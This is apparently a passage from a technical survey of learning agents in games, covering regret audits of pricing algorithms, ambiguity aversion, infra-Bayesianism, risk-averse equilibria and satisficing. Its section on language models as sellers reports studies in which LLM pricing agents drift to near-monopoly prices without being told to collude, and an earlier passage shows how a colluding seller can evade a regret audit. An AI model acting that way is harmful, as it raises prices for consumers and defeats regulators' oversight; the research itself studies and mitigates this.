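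Why not test for external regret, which is easier to keep low? The 2025 paper answers with an example in which two sellers with zero costs earn these amounts per round, leaving out some tiny adjustments:

| | Second seller charges 1 | Second seller charges 2 | Second seller charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.3 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| First seller charges 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.7, 0.45 |
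| First seller charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In equilibrium both charge 2. Suppose the second seller is a mean-based learner, and the first charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100. During the first phase, the learner's totals for prices 1 and 3 are almost equal, with 1 slightly ahead, so it charges 1. Its total for price 2 falls 85 points behind. When the first seller switches to 3, the learner soon does too. Price 2 would now earn the learner 0.075 more per round than price 3, but the total for price 2 would take 1,133 rounds to catch up, and the second phase lasts only 1,100.

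The first seller earns 2,644.5 over the 2,100 rounds, compared with 2,583 in equilibrium, and the learner earns 1,655.5, compared with 1,617. Neither has external regret, because always charging 3 would have earned each of them the same amount. Both have swap regret, because the first seller would have earned more by charging 2 in the first phase, and the learner by charging 2 in the second. The gain from the manipulation is only 2.4 per cent, so the example proves that the loophole exists but not that it is large.

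The swap-regret audit would also catch the second seller in the market without threats, though not the learner. The second seller earns 0.37 per round against a learner that charges almost 1, but could have earned nearly 1 by pricing just below the learner.

A seller can still go undetected if the auditor doesn't know its costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners without memory, which mostly charged 0.60 and 0.65 when the equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor using a regret threshold of 0.006 would catch the seller only by ruling out the higher cost.

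Recent laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Senate, are meant to limit implicit communication between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules would also cover algorithms that compete properly. In their example, a learner's three actions have payoffs of 1/2, −1 and 0 for 500 rounds, and then −1, 1 and 0 for another 500. To avoid swap regret, the learner must play the first action throughout the first half, which earns it 250. It can then play that action for at most 250 more rounds. Beyond that, it would have done better by playing the third action whenever it played the first. It must play the second action in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least 250 in total, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0. The learner's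 choices therefore carry valuable information about what it faces, and the paper proves that in some games this also happens when the opponent is an ordinary learning algorithm.

The result supports judging algorithms by their prices and regret instead of banning every exchange of information. It is a weaker objection to rules for ordinary pricing markets, because the proof relies on specially constructed games. In the logit market, no-swap-regret learners settle close to a single price, so neither can learn much from variations in the other's price.

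### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with a record of recent periods and a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level although nobody told the agents to collude.

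*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the evidence on why pricing agents end up with high prices. The agents tended to charge more after their rival had charged more. When the experimenters inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the game from that point, the agent raised its price. Inserted reasoning about undercutting was linked to lower prices. The wording of the agents' instructions also matters a great deal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, brought prices down to about $1.03 to $1.05. This is close to cost and below the Nash equilibrium, so the agents gave up profit that an ordinary competitor would have kept.

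Bichler and colleagues varied what the agents saw and how they chose prices. In the logit market, agents that set a price every period and saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, charged close to the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history removed roughly half of the increase over the competitive price. When agents had both restrictions and chose probabilities over prices once every 50 periods, only 13 per cent of the increase remained. In the winner-takes-all market, customers kept 15 per cent of the surplus when two agents with full histories competed and 95 per cent when two restricted agents did.

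The restricted agents also did well against standard learners, taking 71 to 72 per cent of the profit over 2,000 periods by undercutting them while they were still exploring. Agents with full histories were less reliable. One kept its price high while a learner that used its rival's prices stayed just below it and took 71 per cent of the profit. In single runs that mixed different kinds of language-model agent, one agent often held a high price while another undercut it. In one of these runs, an agent stayed at the price ceiling for the last 100 periods, while its rival charged slightly less in a third of them and took 66 per cent of the profit.

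Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the restricted agents. The rule mostly keeps the previous probability of choosing each price, shifts some probability towards recently profitable prices, and moves less readily to higher prices. It reproduced the agents' final prices better than any alternative the researchers tried. It is not a no-regret rule, because some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Against a copy of itself, however, its prices gradually fall to the competitive price, as a domination-avoiding learner's would.

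Agents with full histories look more like Q-learners with memory. In their notes, they often write about anchoring prices or avoiding price wars, and they sometimes reject a profitable undercut because they expect the rival to respond. These notes may not reflect the real reasons for a choice, but the inserted-reasoning experiments by Fish and colleagues suggest that this kind of thinking raises prices. Nisan and Zerah's theorem implies that if two agents kept prices near the monopoly level indefinitely under logit demand, at least one of them is not domination-avoiding. Runs of 300 periods are too short to show that prices would stay that high indefinitely.

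## Distrusting one's probabilities, and aversion to risk

Two sellers that meet every hour can learn each other's behaviour, but a hunter that meets a stranger only once has to guess, so any single probability it assigns to the stranger hunting stag is partly made up. An ambiguity-averse hunter can instead use a range of probabilities, without having to assume the worst possible outcome as it would under plain maximin.

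### The worst of the credible beliefs

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the standard version in 1989 under the name maxmin expected utility. If *P* is the set of probability distributions that the agent finds credible, it solves

$$\max_s\,\min_{p\in P}\,\sum_b p(b)\,u(s,b)$$

This rule is equivalent to expected-utility maximisation when *P* contains a single distribution, and to maximin when *P* contains every distribution. In the second case, an action's expected utility is lowest under the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the other player's most damaging action.

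Suppose a hunter thinks the chance that its partner hunts stag is between *l* and *h*. Hunting stag is then worth 10*l* in the worst case, and hunting hare is worth 3, so the hunter chooses stag only if *l* is at least 0.3, whatever the value of *h*. A hunter whose range runs from 0.2 to 0.9 chooses hare, even though the middle of that range, 0.55, would give stag an expected payoff of 5.5.

This hunter acts just like an expected-utility maximiser who believes the chance is 0.2. The two kinds of agent can behave differently when the worst belief depends on the action. Suppose two agents get 1 if they go to the same one of two places and 0 otherwise, and one of them thinks the other will choose the first place with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Going to either place guarantees it an expected payoff of only 0.3, but tossing a fair coin to choose guarantees 0.5. An ambiguity-averse agent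 therefore strictly prefers to toss the coin, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would not strictly prefer this under any single belief.

### Equilibrium between players with sets of beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy. Peter Klibanoff's 1996 definition of equilibrium lets players be uncertain about each other's strategies. Each player has a strategy and a set of beliefs about what the other will do. The set must include the strategy the other player actually uses, and the player's own strategy must have the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

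The definition doesn't specify how vague the players' beliefs are. In *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, Aryal and Stauber (2014) use beliefs in which the other player could do anything with probability ε. Renou and Schlag gave their regret-minimising players the same kind of belief, so the two rules are easy to compare.

If both hunters go for stag, each treats 1 − ε as the lowest credible probability that the other hunts stag, and hunting stag remains an equilibrium until ε exceeds 0.7. If both go for hare, the worst credible belief is that the other never hunts stag, so hunting hare remains an equilibrium however large ε is. Distrust can therefore eliminate only the better equilibrium, stag. Under minimax regret, by contrast, the hare equilibrium disappeared at 0.3.

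Ambiguity-averse players do better in Chicken. Suppose both drivers swerve, and each puts the lowest credible chance of the other swerving at 1 − ε. At that chance, swerving is worth 3 − ε and going straight is worth 4 − 4ε, so neither driver wants to go straight once ε reaches 1/3. Both swerving is then an equilibrium and gives each driver 3, compared with 8/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. When ε exceeds 1/3, the equilibria in which one driver goes straight disappear.

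Each driver could still get 4 by going straight, given what the other is doing, so distrust lowers each one's payoff by 1. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for players who are unsure of their payoffs. When such players plan for the worst case, they end up in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, and the most any of them could gain by switching equals the payoff lost to the uncertainty. The paper also proves the converse, that any approximate equilibrium becomes exact under some form of uncertainty. This makes the theory too flexible, because an analyst who chooses the uncertainty after seeing how the players behaved can explain a great deal.

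### Rejecting one's own plan

New information can make an ambiguity-averse agent worse off. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014), an agent must predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. It first sees a signal, but has no idea how the signal relates to the quantity. Suppose a correct prediction earns a point. Before seeing the signal, the agent's best plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal is, which earns 2/3 of a point on average.

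When the signal arrives, the agent updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. Since the signal could mean anything, the updated set contains every probability from 0 to 1, and the most the agent can now guarantee itself is 1/2, by tossing a coin. The agent knows in advance that this will happen whichever signal it sees, so it would give up as much as a sixth of a point to avoid looking.

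Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution from the agent's set. The agent should stick to its plan if the bookie picks before the signal appears, but use the coin if the bookie picks afterwards. An agent that switches from the plan to the coin has changed its assumption about when the bookie picks.

Aryal and Stauber show what this does to a game with several moves. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. After O the game ends. Otherwise player 2 chooses M or N without seeing whether player 1 chose L or R. Player 2's payoffs are:

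| | Player 1 chose L | Player 1 chose R | Player 1 chose O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays M | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| Player 2 plays N | 101 | 100 | −1 |

Player 2 expects R but, with ε = 0.1, allows a 10% chance of anything else. Before the game, the worst case is that this 10% falls entirely on O, which gives player 2 a payoff of −1 whatever player 2 has planned. The worst-case expected payoff is then 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 = 90.8 for M and 89.9 for N, so player 2 plans to play M.

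If player 2 gets to move, it knows that player 1 didn't choose O, so the worst case now puts the doubtful tenth of the probability on L. M then guarantees an expected payoff of only 90.9, while N guarantees 100. Player 2 therefore abandons its plan and plays N, except for a 1/102 probability of playing M as a hedge.

Kuhn's theorem implies that, for expected-utility maximisers, choosing a strategy in advance does as well as choosing at each move if they remember their own moves and what they have seen. Ambiguity-averse players may choose differently in the two cases, depending on how they update their beliefs. Someone who reduces a long game to a table of complete strategies may therefore predict behaviour that the agents won't carry out.

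Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) proposed a repair. The agent enlarges its set so that any credible chance of reaching a decision can be combined with any credible belief about what happens there. In the example, the enlarged set includes a 10 per cent chance of O together with a 9 per cent chance of L, so the probability of something other than R can now be as high as 19 per cent. This makes Player 2 more fearful, so it plans from the start to play N almost always, and its plan and its later choice become consistent.

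Enlarging the players' sets of beliefs so that they keep to their plans can fail when there are three players. Aryal and Stauber add a player 3 who learns different things than player 2 does, and show that a set of beliefs about player 1 enlarged to suit player 2 doesn't in general suit player 3. If players 2 and 3 must share the same beliefs about player 1, and player 3 treats the other players' choices as independent, then for some payoffs one of them will abandon a plan. A designer can have the agents foresee their own later choices and plan around them, or let them disagree about player 1.

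### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of ambiguity aversion for AI agents. Its starting point is that an agent's world contains other systems at least as complicated as the agent. The agent's hypotheses therefore can't include a complete description of that world, and an ordinary Bayesian learner may become confident in something false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open.

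The main change concerns updating. The agent attaches a weight *λ* and an offset *b* to each distribution *μ* in its set, and values a policy with payoff *f* at

$$\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)}\big(\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent reduces *λ* to reflect how likely the observation was under *μ*, and adds to *b* what it would have earned, on average, in the cases now ruled out. In the game with L, R and O, player 2 would still count the one-in-ten chance of losing 1, even though it knows that O didn't happen. M would still be worth 90.8 and N 89.9, so player 2 would keep to its plan. This is the right choice against a bookie who had to commit first. The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on payoffs it can no longer receive.

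The theory treats other agents as part of the environment. If another agent's behaviour falls within the set, the infra-Bayesian agent's average payoff is at least the value it calculated. Because the infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, this guarantee also covers opponents that predict its policy and respond to it. But the guarantee is a minimum payoff for one agent, much like a security level, and doesn't determine what two infra-Bayesian agents would do when they meet.

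*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tests it on small problems. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round, however well the first arm does. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm.

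Their version of Newcomb's problem replaces the thousand and the million dollars with 1 and 10. When the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, the best policy is to take only the closed box, and the agent does so. It does this because it chooses a policy that the predictor can read, and evidential decision theory gives the same answer. Ambiguity aversion plays no part, since the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy exactly.

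The most informative test is a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000, which the reported losses imply is 1 per cent per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. These are the results for it and for a Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected payoff:

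| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent only ties with a Bayesian whose prior is right, and its large win is over one whose prior is about as wrong as it could be. A little doubt would have protected that Bayesian too. The better arm is worth 0.4 more per pull in a safe world but loses 10 on average in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm is better avoids it once the chance of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's, and equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

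### Risk aversion combined with noisy choice

An ambiguity-averse agent treats every belief in the set as equally credible and every belief outside it as impossible. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) uses a softer version, in which agents consider departures from the other player's actual strategy but give less weight to larger ones.

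They measure risk with a convex risk measure, a function that assigns a number to each gamble and satisfies three conditions. A gamble that always pays at least as much as another is no riskier, adding a sure amount lowers the risk by that amount, and a blend of two gambles is no riskier than the average of the two. Any such measure is equivalent to imagining an adversary who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but pays a penalty for doing so. If *q* is the other player's strategy and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, a strategy *s* is worth

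$$V(s)=\min_p\Big[\sum_b p(b)\,u(s,b)+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,KL(p,q)\Big]=-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\sum_b q(b)\,e^{-\tau u(s,b)}$$

A larger *τ* lowers the adversary's penalty for departing from the agent's probabilities and makes the agent more risk-averse. For a hunter whose partner hunts stag half the time, hunting stag is worth 5 when *τ* is close to zero, 3.8 when it is 0.1 and 2.8 when it is 0.2, by which point hunting hare is better.

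For single actions this is not a new decision rule, because *V* ranks them exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −*e*<sup>−τu</sup> would. It differs from expected-utility maximisation when the agent randomises. The agent averages over its own coin toss first and is cautious only about what the other player does, so randomising can be a hedge, as it was for the agent choosing between two meeting places.

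The second ingredient is noise. The agent takes better actions more often, but does not always take the best one. In the common logit form, the probability of an action with value *V* is proportional to *e*<sup>V/κ</sup>, where *κ* sets the amount of noise. If stag is worth 5 and hare 3, an agent with *κ* = 1 hunts stag 88 per cent of the time. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy is the noisy, risk-averse response to the other's. The equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as *τ* and *κ* go to zero, and maximin play as *τ* grows without limit and *κ* goes to zero.

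### Why the payoffs stop mattering

Nash equilibria are hard to compute because each player's payoff can depend on the other's strategy in any way. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating each player's imagined adversary as another player, which turns a two-player game into a four-player one.

Each real player now plays the original game only against its own adversary, and whatever one gains from the payoff table the other loses, so the payoffs cancel when the four players' incentives are added up. The two real players still affect each other, but only through the penalties, which don't involve the payoffs. If there is enough noise relative to those penalties, the average play of ordinary no-regret learners in the four-player game gives the equilibrium of the original game. Under somewhat stronger conditions, that equilibrium is also unique.

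With the Kullback–Leibler penalty and a form of noise that strongly discourages very small probabilities, the condition is

$$\kappa_1\,\kappa_2\,\tau_1\,\tau_2\ge 1$$

Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing both noise levels by ten and multiplying both levels of risk aversion by ten. This leaves the product unchanged, so the condition can hold for any payoffs. But to meet it, agents that make few mistakes have to be very risk-averse, so they play close to maximin rather than a Nash equilibrium.

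Mazumdar and colleagues also matched people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent, using parameter values that satisfy their condition. This is weak evidence that the model describes people, because it has four adjustable parameters per game, two for each player, while average play in a game with two actions per player consists of only two numbers.

Longer games add the problem of valuing future positions. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, proved that a form of Q-learning converges in any two-player game of this type if the agents don't care too much about the future. At each step, the algorithm works out the risk-averse equilibrium at the next position and uses its value to update its estimates. The proof requires the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one step ahead,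 to satisfy

$$\gamma\le\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+2L\big(\sqrt{|A_1|}+\sqrt{|A_2|}\big)}$$

where |*A*<sub>1</sub>| and |*A*<sub>2</sub>| are the numbers of actions, *α* measures how strongly noise and penalties steady the game, and *L* how sharply the penalty can change. With two actions each and *α* equal to *L*, the limit is 0.15, so a point in the next round can count for only 15 per cent of a point now. Reaching the more usual 0.9 would require *α* to be about 51 times *L*.

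A year later, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) relaxed the requirements on noise and risk aversion, and proved convergence for a method that updates the agent's policy faster than its value estimates. In tests on an inspection game, a chase and a cooperation task on a grid, learning was more stable than with risk-neutral methods.

### Partners the agent did not train with

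Agents that train together often come to rely on each other's habits and do badly with partners they didn't train with. One remedy is worst-case training. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent with whichever mixture of partners from a fixed pool is currently worst for it. The resulting policy guarantees a minimum average payoff with every mixture of partners in that pool. In cooking tasks, it was more robust than policies trained by self-play or with a uniform mixture of partners. The agent doesn't have to prepare for partners that sabotage the task, because the pool contains only partners that learned to play the game.

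Risk aversion towards a partner can even raise payoffs. In an example by Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Both lose half the square of the remaining distance, and each also loses half the square of its own effort. Risk-neutral robots push 1/3 each on average, because each leaves some of the work to the other. Risk-averse robots guard against a partner that does too little, and push

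$$\frac{1}{3-\tau\kappa/2}$$

At *τκ* = 1, each agent pushes 0.4, which is the best they could do together, and each agent's loss from their average efforts falls from 0.111 to 0.1. As *τκ* approaches 2, each pushes nearly 0.5 and this loss rises to 0.125, worse than with no risk aversion.

Qu and colleagues also prove that enough risk aversion rules out equilibria in which one of two otherwise identical agents does much more of the work. This helps an agent that will later meet a partner that does little work, but sharing effort equally is inefficient when one agent could do the whole job. In their experiments, standard training repeatedly produced free-riders. Risk-averse training did not, and its agents worked better with unfamiliar partners. A small test with language models gave similar results.

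Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, compared risk-averse agents with noisy but risk-neutral ones and with agents that compute Nash equilibria. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the researchers replaced the partner's move with a fixed action 30 per cent of the time. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their original return, while Nash agents, risk-neutral agents and the least risk-averse agents kept less than 40 per cent. When moderately risk-averse agents were paired with Nash agents they had not encountered before, they earned about two to three times as much as their partners. The noisy risk-neutral agents had no such advantage, so noise alone doesn't explain it. These results compare the two members of a pair and don't show that the pair produced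 more together.

Risk aversion reduced returns only slightly in Overcooked when agents played with their usual partners, but it reduced them a great deal in a Stag Hunt on a grid. In the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When Gonzales and colleagues made one partner unreliable, the hare hunters kept almost all of their return and the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these changes are relative to what each pair earned originally, and the stag hunters would have to lose two thirds of their return before the hare hunters earned more.

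## Settling for good enough

A satisficing hunter keeps hunting whatever it hunted last time, as long as the payoff reaches its aspiration level. It doesn't have to compare stag with hare under every belief it finds credible, as a cautious hunter does. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people who lack the information or computing power to find the best option search until they find an acceptable one.

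### From Simon's idea to an algorithm

Simon's idea leaves open how high the aspiration should be and what a disappointed agent should do. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied agents whose aspirations change with experience. A simple version works as follows:

1. Play the current action and observe the payoff *r*.
2. If *r* is at least the aspiration *α*, keep the action. Otherwise switch to the other one.
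3. Move the aspiration towards the payoff just received:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\lambda\alpha_t+(1-\lambda)r_t$$

The number *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and the aspiration changes more slowly when *λ* is closer to 1. For games with more than two actions, *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) has dissatisfied agents choose their next action at random. In both versions, the agent uses only its own payoffs and doesn't need to know that another player exists.

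Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with *λ* set to 0.9. Both start with an aspiration of 1.5, which is between the payoffs for mutual defection (1) and mutual cooperation (2). In round 3, the first agent defects by mistake.

| Round | Aspirations | Actions | Payoffs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Both switch |
| 2 | 1.45, 1.45 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | Both keep |
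| 3 | 1.51, 1.51 | Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | First keeps, second switches |
| 4 | 1.65, 1.35 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Both switch |
| 5 | 1.59, 1.32 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | Both keep |
| 6 | 1.63, 1.39 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | Both keep |

Mutual defection disappoints both agents, so they abandon it together. Mutual cooperation satisfies both, and their aspirations climb towards 2 without passing it, so they go on cooperating. The mistake in round 3 earns the first agent 3 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, use this kind of sequence to explain why cooperators don't learn that defection earns more. The victim soon defects too, which wipes out the gain. The victim is only reacting to its own low payoff, although its defection looks like deliberate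 punishment.

Different starting aspirations can change the outcome. If both agents start at 0.8 and defect, 1 point satisfies them and they defect forever. If only the second agent starts at 0.8, the first tries cooperating while the second still defects and gets 3. This raises the second agent's aspiration to 1.04, so the next round of mutual defection disappoints both, and they cooperate from round 4. If both start at 2.5, even mutual cooperation disappoints them at first. They switch together between cooperating and defecting until their aspirations fall below 2, and they cooperate permanently from round 8.

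### How often pairs end up cooperating

Karandikar and colleagues added two kinds of randomness. A dissatisfied agent switches with a probability that depends on how far its payoff fell short of its aspiration, and aspirations occasionally jump at random. They proved that if aspirations change slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time.

The jumps help because mutual defection is easier to escape than mutual cooperation. If one defector's aspiration rises slightly above 1, that agent may try cooperating, which raises its partner's aspiration too, as in the example with unequal starts. Mutual cooperation gives way to lasting mutual defection only if aspirations fall from about 2 to 1 before the agents happen to cooperate again, which is unlikely when aspirations change slowly.

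*Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters, 2001) studied the version without random jumps. *Multi-agent learning Satisficing strategies* (Chu and van Vliet, 2011) describes the earlier paper's simulations. A player who defected against a cooperator got 1 and the cooperator got 0. Mutual cooperation gave each player more than 0.5, and mutual defection gave each something between 0 and the payoff for mutual cooperation. In 5,000 runs with randomly drawn settings, 74 per cent ended in mutual cooperation, 25 per cent in a four-round cycle and 1 per cent in mutual defection. Pairs that started with the same action ended in mutual cooperation in 81.6 per cent of runs, compared with 66.7 per cent for pairs that started with different actions.

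In the four-round cycle, the agents take turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection in between. An agent that has just been exploited has such a low aspiration that mutual defection satisfies it. Its partner's aspiration has just risen, so the partner is dissatisfied, switches to cooperating and is exploited next. With the payoffs in the table above, each agent would average 1.25 in this cycle instead of 2. The cycle can continue only if *λ* is about 0.71 or less, because above that the aspiration updates too slowly for one exploitation to lower it far enough.

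Stimpson and colleagues then chose settings that favoured cooperation: slow updating, high starting aspirations, similar starting behaviour and a large gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. All 5,000 runs ended in cooperation. When Chu and van Vliet repeated the experiment, 94.1 per cent of runs ended in cooperation, and allowing up to 100,000 rounds raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Agents using the rule therefore cooperate very often under these conditions, but perhaps not always.

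### Keeping a dominated action

A no-regret learner stops cooperating because defecting would have scored one more point in every round. A satisficer compares the 2 points from mutual cooperation with its aspiration, not with the 3 it could have had by defecting, so it can keep playing a dominated action indefinitely.

This difference comes from the decision rule, not from what the agents can observe. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) reports that satisficers with high starting aspirations usually learned to cooperate in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with more players and actions. The no-regret algorithm EXP3 learned to defect in the same game, although it also observes only its own payoffs.

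Satisficers also did well in other games. In a Stag Hunt where a lone stag hunter lost 125, two satisficers learned to hunt stag and got 100 each, while EXP3 and two kinds of Q-learner settled for hare and got 50 each. In Chicken, two satisficers both swerved and got 86 each, whereas with the other learners one driver usually went straight. In all 50 random games that Crandall and Goodrich generated with five actions per player, pairs of satisficers settled within about 100 rounds, while the other learners were still changing after 15,000.

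But a satisficer also ignores better options when taking them would provoke no response. If its partner always cooperates, a satisficer with an aspiration of 1.5 can keep collecting 2 points a round even though defecting would bring 3. Satisficers also can't learn to take turns. In a game where at most one player can win 100 each round and the other gets nothing, Crandall and Goodrich's satisficers kept choosing at random and averaged about 33. Alternating wins would have given each an average of 50.

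Cooperation also depends on meeting the same partner again. Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a population of agents with changing aspirations and found that the share cooperating in the long run was always below half. In a large population with changing partners, an agent that switches to defection after being exploited mostly harms agents that did nothing wrong, so the original defector keeps its gain.

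Larger groups have a related problem, because everyone has to be satisfied at once. In Stimpson and Goodrich's game, each agent divides units of a resource between itself and the group. The average payoff is 1 if everyone gives everything and 0 if nobody gives anything. With *λ* at 0.99 and high starting aspirations, pairs of satisficers averaged close to 1. With ten agents and several possible contributions, the average fell towards 0.5, which is what agents would get by contributing at random. Q-learners did badly even in pairs, where they cooperated about 40 per cent of the time when they had two actions. In groups of ten, they cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

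### Meeting a different rule

Two rules that each cooperate with their own kind can fail to cooperate with each other. Chu and van Vliet show a satisficer playing against tit-for-tat, with *λ* at 0.5 and every payoff one point higher than those used here. The satisficer's starting aspiration is above the payoff for mutual cooperation, so it defects in the second round. After that, it repeats a cycle of exploiting tit-for-tat, defecting alongside it and being exploited. With the payoffs used here, each agent averages 4/3 in this cycle. Slower updating wouldn't help, because the satisficer's aspiration stays above 1 when both defect. A little randomness would help, because if the satisficer sometimes cooperated again after being exploited, tit-for-tat would cooperate too.

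If the partner switches to permanent defection, a cooperating satisficer with an aspiration of 1.5 and *λ* at 0.9 alternates between cooperating and defecting for seven rounds, and is exploited in four of them. By round 8 its aspiration has fallen below 1, so it defects from then on and gets its security level. It can't settle for being exploited, because its aspiration started above 0 and never falls as low as the payoff of 0 from being exploited. An agent whose aspiration started at 0 would be content to cooperate with a defector forever.

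With more than two actions, even an agent with a high starting aspiration can settle for being exploited. While everyone else contributes nothing, its aspiration keeps falling, and it may accept the payoff from a small contribution before it happens to try contributing nothing. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that this is unlikely if the aspiration updates slowly, with *λ* close to 1. With eleven possible contributions and *λ* at 0.99, their formula guarantees only about a 60 per cent chance that the agent learns to contribute nothing. At 0.999 the guaranteed chance exceeds 99.99 per cent, but learning takes about ten times as long.

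A patient defector can do better than one that always defects, by keeping the satisficer's aspiration high. If it repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and then defects for two, the satisficer gets 2, 2, 0 and 1 in each cycle. That average of 1.25 keeps the satisficer's aspiration above 1, so it returns to cooperation each time. The defector averages 2, the same as it would get by always cooperating, so with these payoffs it has no selfish reason to defect. If exploiting a cooperator paid 3.5 instead of 3, the defector would average 2.125 and do better than by always cooperating.

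Crandall and Goodrich call this method pumping, and show that it can do more damage in other games. In one zero-sum game, a safe action gives the satisficer 2 or 3, and a risky one gives it 4 or −9. The opponent keeps the safe payoff at 3 until the satisficer's aspiration rises above 2, then lowers the payoff to 2. Because this is below its aspiration, the satisficer tries the risky action and loses 9. Updating the aspiration more slowly reduces the average loss, because the aspiration then stays closer to the payoffs the agent has been receiving.

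It doesn't remove the danger. If the satisficer also has an action that yields at most 1.8, repeated pumping can eventually make it settle for that action, although it could guarantee itself 2. The opponent doesn't have to be especially clever. In a game of this kind, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to exploit a satisficer with *λ* at 0.99, though not one with *λ* at 0.999.

### Repairing the rule

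Starting with a very high aspiration can keep a player from settling too early, but it can backfire when one player has a safe option. In another of Crandall and Goodrich's games, the first player can always get 88, while the best joint outcome gives the first player 100 and the second 75. If both start with aspirations of 100, the first player's aspiration usually falls to 88 before the second player's reaches 75. The first player then settles for the safe action, and the second can get no more than 50. Random starting aspirations sometimes worked better in this game, but they did clearly worse in one of the other games and in the 50 random games.

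Crandall and Goodrich's repair, called SALT, lets the agent learn which aspirations pay off:

1. Play at random for a while to estimate the highest possible payoff and the action with the best worst case.
2. Start with an aspiration just above the highest payoff, and then satisfice as usual.
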